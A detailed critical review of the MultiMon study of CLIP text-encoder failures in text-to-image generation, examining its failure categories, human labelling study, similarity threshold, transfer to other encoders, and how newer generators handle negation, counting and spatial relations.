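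The scraped pairs clearly helped GPT-4 find more kinds of failure. Homonyms may not have come from them, since GPT-4 suggested homonyms even without the scraped pairs, and the homonym pairs it wrote almost never passed. A current language model would probably name more of the listed kinds without seeing the pairs, if only because its training data likely includes papers on these failures.

### Are there really 14 kinds?

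Several of the kinds overlap. "A sky without clouds" would fit under both negation and absence. Subtle differences and near synonyms both concern sentences with slightly different meanings, and one pair that GPT-4 seems to have written for subtle differences, a "slightly cloudy" and a "heavily overcast" day, is about intensity. Quantifiers and numerical differences both concern how many things there are. The same evidence would support a list of 11 kinds that merges negation with absence, subtle differences with near synonyms, and quantifiers with numerical differences.

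The comparison between language models has a similar problem, because Tong and colleagues grouped quite different descriptions under the same name. Claude's description of "homonyms" is about metaphors, idioms and abstract language. Its description of "quantifiers" includes singular and plural nouns and the number of people in a scene, which covers much of "numerical differences", a kind the paper says Claude missed. GPT-3.5's description of "subject identity" is about sentence structure, although its example is a man and a woman in white shirts. The paper gives no rule for when to group two descriptions, so the totals of 14, 11 and 8 depend partly on how Tong and colleagues chose to group them.

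For example, Claude's version of "absence vs presence" describes pairs in which one sentence includes an extra detail, such as an audience. New pairs based on this description had a success rate of 96.1%. But an extra detail seldom makes two prompts exclude each other. In the example above, one image can match both "a dog" and "a brown dog".

The success rate measures how well a description predicts CLIP's behavior, but it can't detect this problem because it uses the same CLIP similarity as the original search. Two prompts with the same meaning could easily score above 0.88. MultiMon also doesn't apply a DistilRoBERTa limit to the new pairs, so the only safeguard is the instruction to write sentences that call for different images. Some of GPT-4's own pairs are doubtful. For example, "a table with several books" and "a table with a few books" could both describe a table with four books.

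#### Categories that may be too broad

Some of the 14 kinds overlap, and others may combine several different failures. Spatial relations, for example, include near and far, above and below, and in front and behind. CLIP could handle one of these contrasts well even though the rate for the whole group is 89.6%. Similarities vary more from pair to pair for attributes than for any other kind, which might mean that CLIP handles some attributes much better than others.

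Research on AI agents suggests that one broad category of failure can cover many different causes. Agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing code or analysing a spreadsheet. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted 961 agent failures in two ways. It first used eight fixed categories, much as FineGRAIN, a benchmark for image generators, uses categories that people chose in advance. A program then grouped the failures by cause, and a language model described each group. The fixed category "incomplete" contained 264 failures, which the program divided into 163 groups. In some, the agent had planned an action but not taken it, while in others it had done the work but stopped before delivering the file. Two more of the fixed categories, for violated instructions and failed verification, contained 107 and 102 groups.

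These numbers make the fixed categories look worse than they are. Of the 505 groups, 381 contain a single failure, which isn't enough to establish a pattern. The total also depends heavily on the settings. When Huang and colleagues removed a rule that splits up loosely connected groups, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one of those held 650 failures. There may be no correct number of kinds of failure, for agents or for text encoders. A description is useful if it is narrow enough to guide a repair but still covers more than one case.

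ProbeAgent checks its descriptions more strictly than MultiMon does. Each description has to fit every failure in its group and exclude the most similar failures outside it. In a test with 30 failures, two annotators accepted the assigned description 90.0% of the time and rejected a similar description from another group 83.3% of the time. A rule like this would probably have caught MultiMon's overlap between negation and absence.

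Like MultiMon, Huang and colleagues test their explanations on new cases. They run the agent on new tasks that keep the suspected cause of a failure but change the setting. Of the 119 explanations they tested, 48 had failures that didn't recur in any new task, 26 had failures that recurred in some but fewer than two thirds, and only 20 had failures that recurred in at least two thirds. The other 25 had too few new tasks for a verdict. These results aren't comparable with MultiMon's success rates, which were higher for almost all of its kinds of failure, because ProbeAgent runs the whole agent again, while MultiMon's success rate involves only the text encoder and no picture.

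*ProbeLLM* (2026), an earlier system in the same line of work, suggests a way to get sharper descriptions. It can show the language model a group's most typical failures along with borderline ones, and it matches each borderline failure with the most similar input that the tested model handled correctly. MultiMon shows GPT-4 only pairs that CLIP confuses. If CLIP distinguished "one dog" from "two dogs" but confused "six birds" with "eleven birds", GPT-4 couldn't know that CLIP handles small numbers correctly. Adding some pairs that CLIP does distinguish would take almost no extra computation, since MultiMon has already calculated their similarities.

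#### What the list may leave out

The language model sees only the 150 top-ranked pairs, so it may miss kinds of failure that are common further down the ranking, where similarities are slightly lower. Tong and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 pairs belong to each kind, so the list doesn't show which failures are frequent.

Tong and colleagues also give no estimate of how many kinds of failure they missed. Claude and GPT-3.5 added nothing to GPT-4's list, but this is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete, because all three models worked from the same scraped pairs and the answers were all sorted under one set of names. A better check would be to draw random samples from the millions of remaining pairs until no new kinds appeared. Another would be to add pairs that show a known weakness to the collection and see whether the language model describes it.

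### Steering the search towards one application

Developers often care about failures in one area. Tong and colleagues tried two ways of steering MultiMon, with self-driving as their main example.

The first uses the GPT-3.5 filter described above. From the scraped pairs that passed it, GPT-4 found five kinds of failure. Negation, temporal differences and spatial relationships each had a success rate of 100%. Differences of degree, such as a car moving "slowly" or "very slowly", had a rate of 96.3%, and attributes of objects, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist crossing the street, had a rate of 41.0%. The average was 87.5%, compared with 71% for the general list. The closest counterparts of these five kinds in the general list average 84%, so most of the improvement comes from which kinds are included. GPT-3.5 also classified 98.5% of the new pairs as relevant to self-driving, but this is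 a weak check because the same model had selected the scraped pairs.

Like the wind turbine pair, some of these contrasts suit video better than still images, because the same photograph could show a car that is stopping or one that is not.

The second way of steering keeps the 14 general descriptions and asks the language model to write pairs about a particular topic. For self-driving, the average success rate was 74.6%, and GPT-3.5 judged 95.0% of the pairs relevant. Tong and colleagues also tried Pokémon Go, a phone game that came out after both caption collections, so the captions could not have mentioned it. The success rate was 66.9%, with 82.5% of pairs judged relevant, which suggests that the general descriptions can also work for topics missing from the captions. One pair described a team as either "dominating" or "not dominating" a gym in the game.

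The averages hide large changes in individual kinds:

| Kind of failure | General pairs | Self-driving | Pokémon Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Temporal differences | 96.2% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Absence vs presence | 91.5% | 51.2% | 87.8% |
| Near synonyms | 65.9% | 17.0% | 46.3% |
| Actions and states | 41.5% | 94.7% | 61.0% |
| Attributes | 35.3% | 51.2% | 92.0% |

The size of the edits could again explain some of this. GPT-4's general pairs about actions include the two dogs, which differ in almost every word, while one of its self-driving pairs changes only whether an autonomous vehicle is "approaching" or "ignoring" a stop sign. Whatever the cause, success rates depend on the topic and the model that wrote the pairs as well as the kind of failure, so they can't safely rank CLIP's weaknesses. Negation is the exception, because every pair written from GPT-4's descriptions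 of it passed, regardless of the topic or which model wrote it.

### Do such tools help designers more than attackers?

A tool for finding failures can also help people who want to exploit them. Tong and colleagues also tested the content filter of a commercial image generator, and sent the company their results before publishing. They argue that tools like MultiMon help a system's designer more than an attacker.

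One of their reasons is that an attacker needs only one failure, while a designer has to find all of them and so gains more from a systematic search. But a cheap tool can supply the first failure, which may be all the attacker needs, even if the hundredth adds little. The designer's advantage also depends on finding nearly all the failures, and MultiMon offers no way to tell how many it has missed.

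They also point out that companies can run MultiMon on their users' prompts, whereas attackers have to rely on public text. Using those prompts would help a company decide which failures to fix first. But relying on public text is not much of an obstacle to attackers, since all 14 kinds of failure came from public captions and the Pokémon Go experiment extended them to a topic outside those captions.

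Their remaining argument comes from computer security, where experience suggests that attackers find flaws whether or not anyone publishes them, so disclosing flaws early is better because designers can then fix them. Early disclosure works well for ordinary software because, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains, patches usually solve the problem completely and reach users through automatic updates. Fixes for AI models tend to be imperfect. The same work cites Shevlane and Dafoe's tentative conclusion that open publication will increasingly favor attackers as AI models become more capable.

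*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) cites Shapiro and Siegel's earlier finding that the effect of disclosing a weakness depends on how likely attackers are to know about it already and how well defenders can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. The first factor favors disclosing MultiMon's findings, since earlier research had already shown that CLIP neglects word order and that another language encoder has trouble with negation. The second is harder to judge. Tong and colleagues expect CLIP's failures to be difficult to repair, which weakens their case for disclosure, although the small added layer described above did help with attributes.

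*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on a workshop, records one participant's suggestion that flaws nobody can patch may justify more secrecy. It also gives the counterargument that delaying disclosure achieves little if no patch is coming, since security researchers usually keep a flaw secret for a limited time so that the developer can prepare one.

The dispute hardly matters for most of the 14 kinds, because people gain little from causing failures such as drawing too many books. It does matter for content filters. There, the argument of Tong and colleagues is most convincing for a generator that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can update the system and withdraw the old version. They chose such a system for their test partly for this reason. A company can't do the same for an open model that users have already downloaded.

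## MultiMon: what people confirmed and rejected when they looked at the images

MultiMon's success rates involve only the text encoder, so they can't show whether a generator draws a wrong picture. To find out, Tong and colleagues generated images from a sample of pairs and had two people label the images. The labels show how many pairs led to a wrong picture and which pairs didn't require different pictures.

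### The labelling task

The sample contained 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline system. For each pair, Tong and colleagues picked one of four generators at random (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1) and generated one image per prompt, 400 images in all. Two of the paper's three authors labelled every image without knowing whether its pair came from MultiMon or the baseline.

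The labelling screen showed one image next to both prompts of its pair and asked four questions:

- Did prompt 1 generate the image?
- Did prompt 2 generate it?
- Did neither prompt generate it?
- Would the two prompts generate visually identical images?

A pair is a downstream failure if the labeller matches at least one of its images to the wrong prompt or to neither. For example, if the prompt "a bowl with few apples" produces a full bowl and the labeller matches it to "a bowl with many apples", the pair fails.

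The labellers aren't told which prompt produced an image, so they have to work it out from the picture. They therefore can't give the generator the benefit of the doubt, as they might if asked whether a bowl of seven apples matches "few apples". They see one image at a time, so the study doesn't directly measure whether the generator drew the same picture for both prompts. A pair also counts as a failure if its two images look quite different but one fits neither prompt. Tong and colleagues don't report how many failures were of this type.

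### What the baseline controls for

The baseline tests whether MultiMon's failure rate depends on its search for similar CLIP embeddings, since generators might fail on any slightly odd prompt that a language model writes. It replaces the search with random pairs of captions from MS-COCO. The language model then describes kinds of failure and writes new pairs from the descriptions, exactly as in MultiMon. One resulting pair is "a woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "a beautiful landscape painting on a wall".

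This example also shows a weakness of the comparison. The two landscape prompts describe very different scenes, so a labeller can match an image to the right prompt even if the painter has six fingers or the wrong brush. With "a street with one traffic light" and "a street with three traffic lights", the labeller can only use the number of lights, and any mistake in that number can make the pair count as a failure. MultiMon's pairs therefore face a stricter test than most baseline pairs. A better control would use equally small edits, such as a change of color, that give the two prompts clearly different CLIP embeddings.

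The blinding may also have been imperfect, since the labellers had designed MultiMon and might have guessed that two nearly identical prompts were more likely to come from it.

### The results

The labellers found downstream failures in 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline's. They also marked about 9% of MultiMon's pairs as visually identical.

The percentages probably refer to 200 verdicts per system, since Tong and colleagues "added together" the two labellers' labels and 100 pairs with one verdict each couldn't give a rate of 20.5%. On that reading, 160 of the verdicts were failures for MultiMon and 41 for the baseline.

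The pair-level rate is higher than the share of wrong images because one wrong image is enough to fail a pair. If 80% of pairs fail, anywhere from 40% of images (one in each failing pair) to 80% (both) could be wrong. If mistakes on the two images were independent, a generator that got 45% of its images right would fail about 80% of pairs, since 1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80. The same calculation for the baseline gives about 89% of images right.

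### Why equivalent pairs have to go

An equivalent pair, such as "a nice house" and "a lovely house", can't show a failure, but the labelling task could still score it as one. Suppose the generator draws two perfectly good houses. Nothing in either image points to its prompt, so the labeller guesses:

- The chance of guessing right for one image is 1/2.
- The chance of guessing right for both is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.
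- The chance of at least one wrong label is therefore 3/4.

So a faultless generator would fail an equivalent pair 75% of the time. A labeller who always chose prompt 1 when in doubt would raise that rate to 100%, because they would get exactly one of the two images wrong in every pair.

Tong and colleagues don't say, in the paper or in the instructions published with the code, whether they removed the pairs marked as identical before calculating the 80%. The baseline figure of 20.5% suggests that they removed none, since it is exactly 41 of the full 200 verdicts, but the baseline may have contained no such pairs.

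If the identical pairs stayed in, how they were scored depends on which instructions the labellers followed. In the paper, labellers match the image to a prompt and also report whether the prompts are identical, so an identical pair could still receive a wrong match and count as a failure. In the instructions that Tong and colleagues published with the code, labellers choose between "input 1", "input 2", "neither" and "visually indistinguishable". A labeller who chose the last option would not have given a wrong match, so the pair would count as a success for the generator.

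The table works out what each possibility would mean, assuming exactly nine identical pairs among the 100:

| Treatment of the nine identical pairs | Real failures per 100 pairs written | Failure rate among valid pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, and all nine scored as failures | 71 | 78% |
| Kept, and scored by guessing (6.75 failures expected) | about 73 | about 80% |
| Kept, and scored as no failure | 80 | 88% |
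| Removed before the calculation | about 73 | 80% |

Identical pairs could thus account for up to 9 of the 80 percentage points, or about 7 if the labellers guessed. In most of these cases, the failure rate among valid pairs hardly changes, because guessing produces failures at nearly the same rate as MultiMon's real pairs. This is reassuring about the headline number but not about the method, because a system that wrote only equivalent pairs would score about 75% on this test, far above the baseline, without finding a single failure, and only the question about identical images would reveal the problem.

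The 9% also depends on how strictly the labellers answered that question. They may have passed some doubtful pairs, such as the tables with "several books" and "a few books". If 20 of the 100 pairs were equivalent and the labellers guessed on all 20, guessing would account for 15 of the 80 failures.

### Why a text score could not replace this judgment

Tong and colleagues counted identical and different pairs in each 0.02 interval of the DistilRoBERTa scale from 0.40 to 1.00. Different pairs outnumbered identical ones in every interval, so removing all pairs above any cut-off, instead of having people check them, would have discarded more good pairs than bad ones.

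Because there are so few identical pairs, this outcome is likely even if the score carries some information. With about 91 different pairs and 9 identical ones, an identical pair would have to be about ten times as likely as a different pair to fall in an interval before identical pairs became the majority there. Nine pairs spread over 30 intervals also give only a very rough estimate of how identical pairs are distributed, so the experiment can't rule out that a better text encoder would help.

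GPT-4 couldn't reliably reject unsuitable pairs either, at least not while it was writing them. It was told to write pairs of prompts that would correspond to different images, but about one pair in eleven didn't.

### The wind turbine, in a photograph and in a video

A text score also doesn't depend on the generated images, which matters for the pair "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion". A short-exposure photograph shows sharp blades whether or not the turbine is turning, so a generator that produces such a picture for both prompts has made no mistake.

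Tong and colleagues found a real failure in VideoFusion, an open-source video generator. When they gave it the prompt "a wind turbine at rest", it produced a turbine with turning blades.

Without the question about identical images, the same pair would count as a failure in both media, but for different reasons. The labeller of the video would correctly match the turning blades to the wrong prompt. The labeller of the still images would have to guess, and would get at least one wrong 75% of the time. Both similarity scores would be the same for the video and the stills, because the text is the same.

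A still picture can sometimes suggest movement, for example with motion blur. If a generator drew blurred blades for the "in motion" prompt and sharp ones for the "at rest" prompt, a labeller could tell the two apart. But a generator that draws sharp blades for both is not wrong, since neither prompt asks for blur. Two prompts are equivalent if one correct picture could serve both, even if a good artist would draw them differently.

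Many of MultiMon's pairs about time and action need this kind of check. "A tree shedding its leaves in autumn" and "a tree that has shed its leaves in autumn" should look different in a photograph, because the branches are bare only in the second. "The car is turning left" and "the car will turn left" may well look the same. The labellers judged whether prompts would produce identical images only for still pictures, so the 9% doesn't apply to video or 3D, where some rejected pairs would become valid. A static 3D model can't show movement either, but it can show the far side of an object, which a single picture hides.

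### How the labels set the 0.88 threshold

Tong and colleagues used the same labels to set the minimum CLIP similarity a new pair needs to count towards MultiMon's success rate. They grouped the labelled pairs by similarity and plotted the failure rate in each group. The rate rose with similarity and jumped at 0.88, where 65% of pairs were failures, so they chose 0.88 as the threshold.

The main text gives 65% as the share of pairs that failed, but the appendix gives it as the share of individual images that were wrong. The plot's caption supports the appendix, since it says 50% would mean exactly one wrong image in every pair, which could be a perfect result for MultiMon. If 65% of the images were wrong, at least 65% of the pairs failed, and possibly all of them.

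A pair that passes the threshold is likely, but not certain, to make a generator fail. If at least 65% of the roughly 816 new pairs that passed lead to a wrong picture, there are at least 530 failures, which is a solid result but well short of the paper's "over one thousand". Likewise, a 100% success rate for negation means that every pair had similar embeddings, but some of those pairs may still have produced correct pictures.

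Pairs below the 0.88 threshold can fail too. Suppose 71 of the 100 pairs in the study were above it, the same proportion as among all the pairs GPT-4 wrote. Even if all 71 failed, the other nine failures would have come from the 29 pairs below it.

The exact position of the jump is uncertain. Tong and colleagues don't give the number of pairs in each group, but if a group had 20, a measured rate of 65% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Equivalent pairs may also have made the rise look steeper than it is, because they tend to have high CLIP similarities and 75% of them would be counted as failures if people guessed. The threshold is also an average over four generators, so it may suit some better than others.

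### How far to trust two labellers and one image per prompt

Accounting only for sampling error, a standard 95% interval for 100 pairs puts the true failure rate for MultiMon's pairs between about 71% and 87%. The baseline's interval is about 14% to 29%, so the gap between the two systems is much too large to be chance. Calculating these intervals from 200 verdicts would be a mistake, because two people looking at the same image don't provide two independent samples of the generator's behavior.

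The sample is too small to estimate failure rates precisely for each generator or each kind of failure. Each generator received about 25 of MultiMon's pairs, so a failure rate of 80% for one generator would have a confidence interval from about 61% to 91%. Each of the 14 kinds of failure would have about seven pairs if the sample covered them evenly. Tong and colleagues report neither breakdown, and they don't explain how they chose the 100 pairs. The study therefore supports the claim that MultiMon's pairs in general cause wrong pictures, but not that all 14 kinds do.

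One image per prompt is also weak evidence about any single pair, because the experiments with seeds showed that the same generator can render the same prompt correctly or incorrectly depending on the starting noise. Lucky and unlucky seeds should roughly balance out over 100 pairs, so this matters less for the 80% figure than for a developer who wants to know whether a particular pair fails consistently.

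#### Agreement between the labellers

The paper doesn't report how often the two labellers agreed, and readers can't work it out from the combined verdicts. If the 160 failure verdicts come from 100 pairs, the labellers may have agreed on every pair, both marking the same 80 as failures. Or they may have agreed on only 60 failures and disagreed on the other 40 pairs. The baseline's total of 41 failure verdicts is odd, so the labellers must have disagreed on at least one pair there, and possibly on as many as 41.

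This was normal at the time. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on image generation. Only 20 included any human evaluation, four of those gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported agreement between raters. By these standards, MultiMon's blinded study, with a baseline and two labels for every image, was better than most.

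Otani and colleagues also measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When crowd workers rated how well images matched ordinary COCO captions, alpha was 0.48. For DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, it was 0.19. These low figures are a reason to measure agreement instead of assuming it, although MultiMon's two labellers probably agreed much more often, because its prompts are short and simple and choosing between two prompts is easier than giving a score out of five.

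How much annotators agree depends heavily on how the task is set up. In a pilot by Otani and colleagues, more specific questions and answer labels raised alpha for the match between image and text from 0.07 to 0.26. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had six trained annotators judge the same images in different ways. For writing inside an image, alpha was 0.63 when they gave one yes-or-no answer for the whole text and 0.89 when they checked it word by word. For visual glitches, alpha rose from 0.39 with a five-point rating to 0.82 when they marked the faulty areas with a brush.

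Eldesokey and colleagues use yes-or-no questions for counts, positions and negation because they consider such facts clear enough for a plain answer. These categories make up much of MultiMon's list. The choice is reasonable, but they didn't compare it with alternatives for these categories. Some of MultiMon's other categories are more a matter of opinion, such as whether an image shows "a curious cat" or "a scared cat", and two labellers may not be enough for them. In the experiments by Eldesokey and colleagues, even the better methods often needed about four annotators before agreement stabilised.

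Current benchmarks show that the missing figures are not hard to provide. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), which tests images containing long passages of text, collects three ratings per image and reports alpha for each aspect of quality. To compare human and automatic rankings of the generators, it calculates intervals by repeatedly resampling whole prompts with all their ratings. The same method would suit MultiMon's study, because resampling whole pairs would keep the two labellers' verdicts on each pair together instead of counting them as independent evidence.

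## MultiMon's failures on other text encoders and on newer image generators

MultiMon found its failures in CLIP's text embeddings, and the images that people labelled came from generators that probably all rely on CLIP. If CLIP is the cause, a generator with a different encoder should avoid many of the failures. To check this, Tong and colleagues gave some of their prompts to two generators with other encoders and repeated the whole search with T5 in place of CLIP.

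### The old prompts on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3

The first test used 27 prompts from the figures in the June 2023 version of the paper, such as "an empty glass" and "a birthday cake with 7 candles". Tong and colleagues ran them on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder, and judged the images by hand. They report that 70.8% of the prompts failed on DeepFloyd and 69.3% on DALL-E 3.

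Neither percentage is possible with one verdict per prompt, since 19 failures out of 27 would be 70.4% and 18 would be 66.7%. The evaluation may have left out some prompts (17 of 24 is 70.8%) or used several images for each. But if every prompt had the same number of images on both generators, no number of images per prompt up to ten gives both percentages. The sample size and margin of error are therefore unknown. If the result was roughly 19 out of 27, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 84%, so the gap between the two generators could be due to chance.

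The prompts were also not a fair sample of MultiMon's output. For the figures, Tong and colleagues ran both prompts of a pair and picked an incorrect image, so nearly all 27 prompts must have already failed at least once. In the labelling study, only about 55% of single images were wrong, if the mistakes within a pair were independent. The 27 prompts failed more often than that on generators without CLIP, most likely because they were chosen from earlier failures. The fall in the failure rate from 100% to about 70% also doesn't show that the other encoders helped, because some of the prompts would have succeeded on the original generator with a new seed. The paper doesn't report such a rerun.

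Unlike the labelling study, this test had no baseline, so we don't know how often DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3 failed on ordinary prompts in late 2023. If they failed often on those too, the 70% figure would be much less remarkable.

Finally, the test uses single prompts rather than pairs. One picture is enough to check whether there are seven candles, but "a small box on the table" and "a slightly tall building" are hard to judge without a second picture for comparison, and "a plane flying below the sky" fits almost any picture of a plane in flight. The test is decent evidence that many of the failures are not unique to CLIP, but we can't use it to estimate what share that is.

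### A second search, with T5 in place of CLIP

For the second test, T5 supplied the similarity scores and GPT-4 again described the failures and wrote new pairs. GPT-4 found eight kinds, with an average success rate of 77.3%:

- time of day, such as sunrise and midnight
- negation and antonyms
- homonyms, such as "orange" the color and the fruit
- comparatives and superlatives
- real and hypothetical situations
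- implied and explicit content, such as a sky with no bird and a sky full of birds
- pronouns, such as "he" and "they"
- semantic roles, such as a knight fighting a dragon and the reverse

The success rate for T5 can't be compared with the 71% for CLIP, because the threshold of 0.88 is based on labelled images for CLIP, and Tong and colleagues report no such calibration for T5. An encoder that gives most sentence pairs high similarity would have more pairs above the same threshold without causing more wrong images.

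Some of the descriptions are also weak. The one for comparatives, about a car following a truck closely or at a safe distance, repeats a description from the self-driving experiment almost word for word. The pair for hypotheticals is "I have a horse" and "If I had a horse", and it isn't clear that the second calls for a picture without a horse.

Tong and colleagues describe two of the kinds of failure, pronouns and time differences, as unique to T5. As evidence, they show prompts of these kinds that fail on DeepFloyd and succeed on Stable Diffusion XL. These are selected examples without a failure rate, but they suggest that the choice of encoder matters for some errors. The list for CLIP also includes "temporal differences", but there the term refers to past, present and future, which is a different failure from the one found in T5.

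### Does a shared encoder spread the same errors?

Tong and colleagues warn, based on their results, that products that reuse one component inherit its flaws, so a prompt that fails on one product tends to fail on the others. They relate this to algorithmic monoculture, in which systems built with similar algorithms or data make the same mistakes, and conclude that components like CLIP need stricter testing than a part used in only one product.

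The transfer test partly undermines this explanation. If CLIP were the main reason that products fail on the same prompts, most of the 27 should have succeeded on DeepFloyd. Tong and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training data may have common blind spots, but T5 and CLIP were trained on different kinds of data. A more likely common source is the data used to train the drawing networks. Captions usually describe what a photograph contains and seldom what it lacks, so any generator trained on them has few examples of "without" and "not" to learn from. This would still be a monoculture of data, which stricter testing of CLIP wouldn't prevent.

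A cleaner test would change the encoder and keep everything else the same. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) came close by replacing the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negation. Accuracy on prompts with a single negated statement went from 44.1% to 44.3%, which is well within chance variation. The two versions used different guidance scales (how strongly the prompt steers the image), so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, the result fits Tong and colleagues' expectation that corrected embeddings alone would not fix existing generators.

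### What current generators do with a prompt

CLIP matters much less in 2026 than it did in 2023. Qwen-Image-2512, for example, uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as its text encoder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Easier Painting Than Thinking*, compared 38 generators and consider stronger encoders a key source of recent gains. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, suggest that a large text encoder may explain why FLUX.2-dev beat several models that handle text and images in one network. Neither study isolates the encoder's effect, and the generators also differ in size and training data.

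Some generators no longer have a separate encoder to examine. HunyuanImage 3.0, for example, combines understanding and generation in a single model. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) leaves the architecture of Gemini 3 Pro Image, also called Nano Banana Pro, unclassified because Google has published too little about it. MultiMon's search needs the embeddings, so it can't run directly on a closed system like this, and a tester can only try pairs found with another encoder.

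Many products also have a language model revise the prompt before generating an image. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examines DALL-E 3, Imagen and GPT-Image, which all do this and return the revised text. If DALL-E 3 already worked this way in 2023, the 69.3% figure reflects the language model and the generator together.

### Negation

Image generators have improved less on negation than on most of the other failures. Elfatairy and colleagues built 4,800 prompts from positive statements ("a red cup") and negated ones ("a non-red cup"), and generated four images per prompt with each of 11 open-weight configurations. They scored the images with object detectors and related tools. An image must show every named object to pass, so an image without a cup fails the prompt "a non-red cup". On 600 images, the automatic verdicts agreed with the majority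 of three annotators slightly better than individual annotators agreed with the other two.

The table gives the accuracy for prompts with one statement. The last column is a sum calculated from the other two.

| Generator | One positive statement | One negated statement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 80.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 105.4 |
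| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 110.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 102.7 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 101.8 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 115.9 |
| FLUX.2-dev (4-bit) | 76.3% | 42.6% | 118.9 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has trouble drawing a red cup on request, so it often avoids one by accident when the prompt rules it out. This can make it appear to handle negation better than FLUX.2-dev, a far newer model. Elfatairy and colleagues warn that a generator can pass a negated prompt without responding to the negation, and they suggest adding a control prompt that doesn't mention the attribute.

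The sum of the two rates is a rougher check, based on the argument from erroneous agreement. Suppose a generator ignored "non-" and drew the same pictures for both prompts. Each picture with the right objects would then pass for exactly one of the two prompts, so the rates could add up to at most 100. A perfect generator would reach 200. The sums for FLUX.2-klein-9B and Qwen-Image are barely above 100, close to what we would expect if the negation had no effect. FLUX.2-dev has the highest sum of the 11, but it is still much closer to 100 than to 200.

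The problem is clearest with color. Across all configurations, accuracy was 85.0% when the prompt specified a color and 31.3% when it excluded one. Of all the failed statements in the benchmark, 41.5% failed because the image showed what the prompt excluded.

The benchmark doesn't include the leading closed systems. Abraham and colleagues tested two of them on scenes of colored cubes, spheres and cylinders, with some negated conditions such as "No object is sphere". In the three groups of conditions about single objects, some of them negated, Gemini 3 Pro Image succeeded 91% to 98% of the time and GPT-Image-2 72% to 75%. They report no separate figure for negation, but Gemini could hardly have scored so high if it had ignored the word "no".

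### Counting

The best generators now mostly get small numbers right. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen-Image scores 0.89 for counting on GenEval, an automatic benchmark of simple prompts. Overall GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Some of the remaining errors may be scoring mistakes, since *EPIC* (2026) describes images that GenEval's scorer rejected but GPT-5.5 judged correct.

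Performance varies more between generators when prompts ask for more objects. Each prompt in Abraham and colleagues' test asked for three to nine objects and added one further condition. Two of the researchers marked every object in the images, and a logic program checked these annotations against the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro Image met both requirements in 85% of cases and GPT-Image-2 in 58%. When the total number of objects was ignored, GPT-Image-2 rose to 83% and Gemini to 89%, so most of the gap between them was due to counting. GPT-Image-2 ran at a low-quality setting to save money, which may have lowered its accuracy.

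Image generators still usually fail when a prompt asks for larger numbers of objects. *GenOlympiad*, a benchmark by Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), consists of prompts chosen to be very hard, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. On the tasks about quantity and precision, Nano Banana Pro met all the requirements 17.1% of the time, GPT-Image-2.5 13.2% and Seedream 5.0 Pro 10.4%. The language model GPT-6 Astra reached 40.8% by writing a program that draws the picture. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 23 times, but an image generator has no built-in counter, as Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*. In their test of 48 difficult prompts, the two best systems, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, lost points mainly for miscounts and distorted shapes.

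### Spatial relations and roles

Generators have become much better at placing objects, but they still make errors in crowded scenes. Li, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with about 15 relations each and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each relation in the resulting images. The share of correct relations was 32.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 72.7% for FLUX.2-dev, 76.9% for GPT-Image-1.5 and 83.4% for Nano Banana Pro. A typical Nano Banana Pro image therefore still had two or three errors.

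Difficulty also depends on the spatial relation. On SpatialGenEval, a benchmark of complex spatial prompts, Liu and colleagues report that Qwen-Image scored 69.2% for position, 38.2% for objects that partly hide others, and 24.4% for comparisons. Viewpoint is another source of error. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) shows generators placing things on the viewer's left when the prompt meant the left of a person in the scene. A tester who writes "to the left of the barista" needs to decide whose left they mean before counting a failure.

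Rules that apply to several objects are harder still. Abraham and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Image succeeded 67% of the time and GPT-Image-2 20% when every object of one kind needed another object in a certain position, such as a sphere behind every cube. Combining conditions also lowers success rates. Gemini's fell from 85% with one condition to 48% with three and 20% with six.

Recent evidence is scarcer on whether generators correctly show who does what to whom. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) documents cases in which changing the order in which a prompt mentions two characters swaps their actions. Unusual roles may be especially difficult, because generators tend to fall back on familiar scenes. Lei and colleagues found that every generator they tested, including Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, scored lower on prompts that contradicted ordinary expectations. But their prompts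 changed laws of nature, not the roles in a chase, so it remains unclear how well the newest generators handle role swaps.

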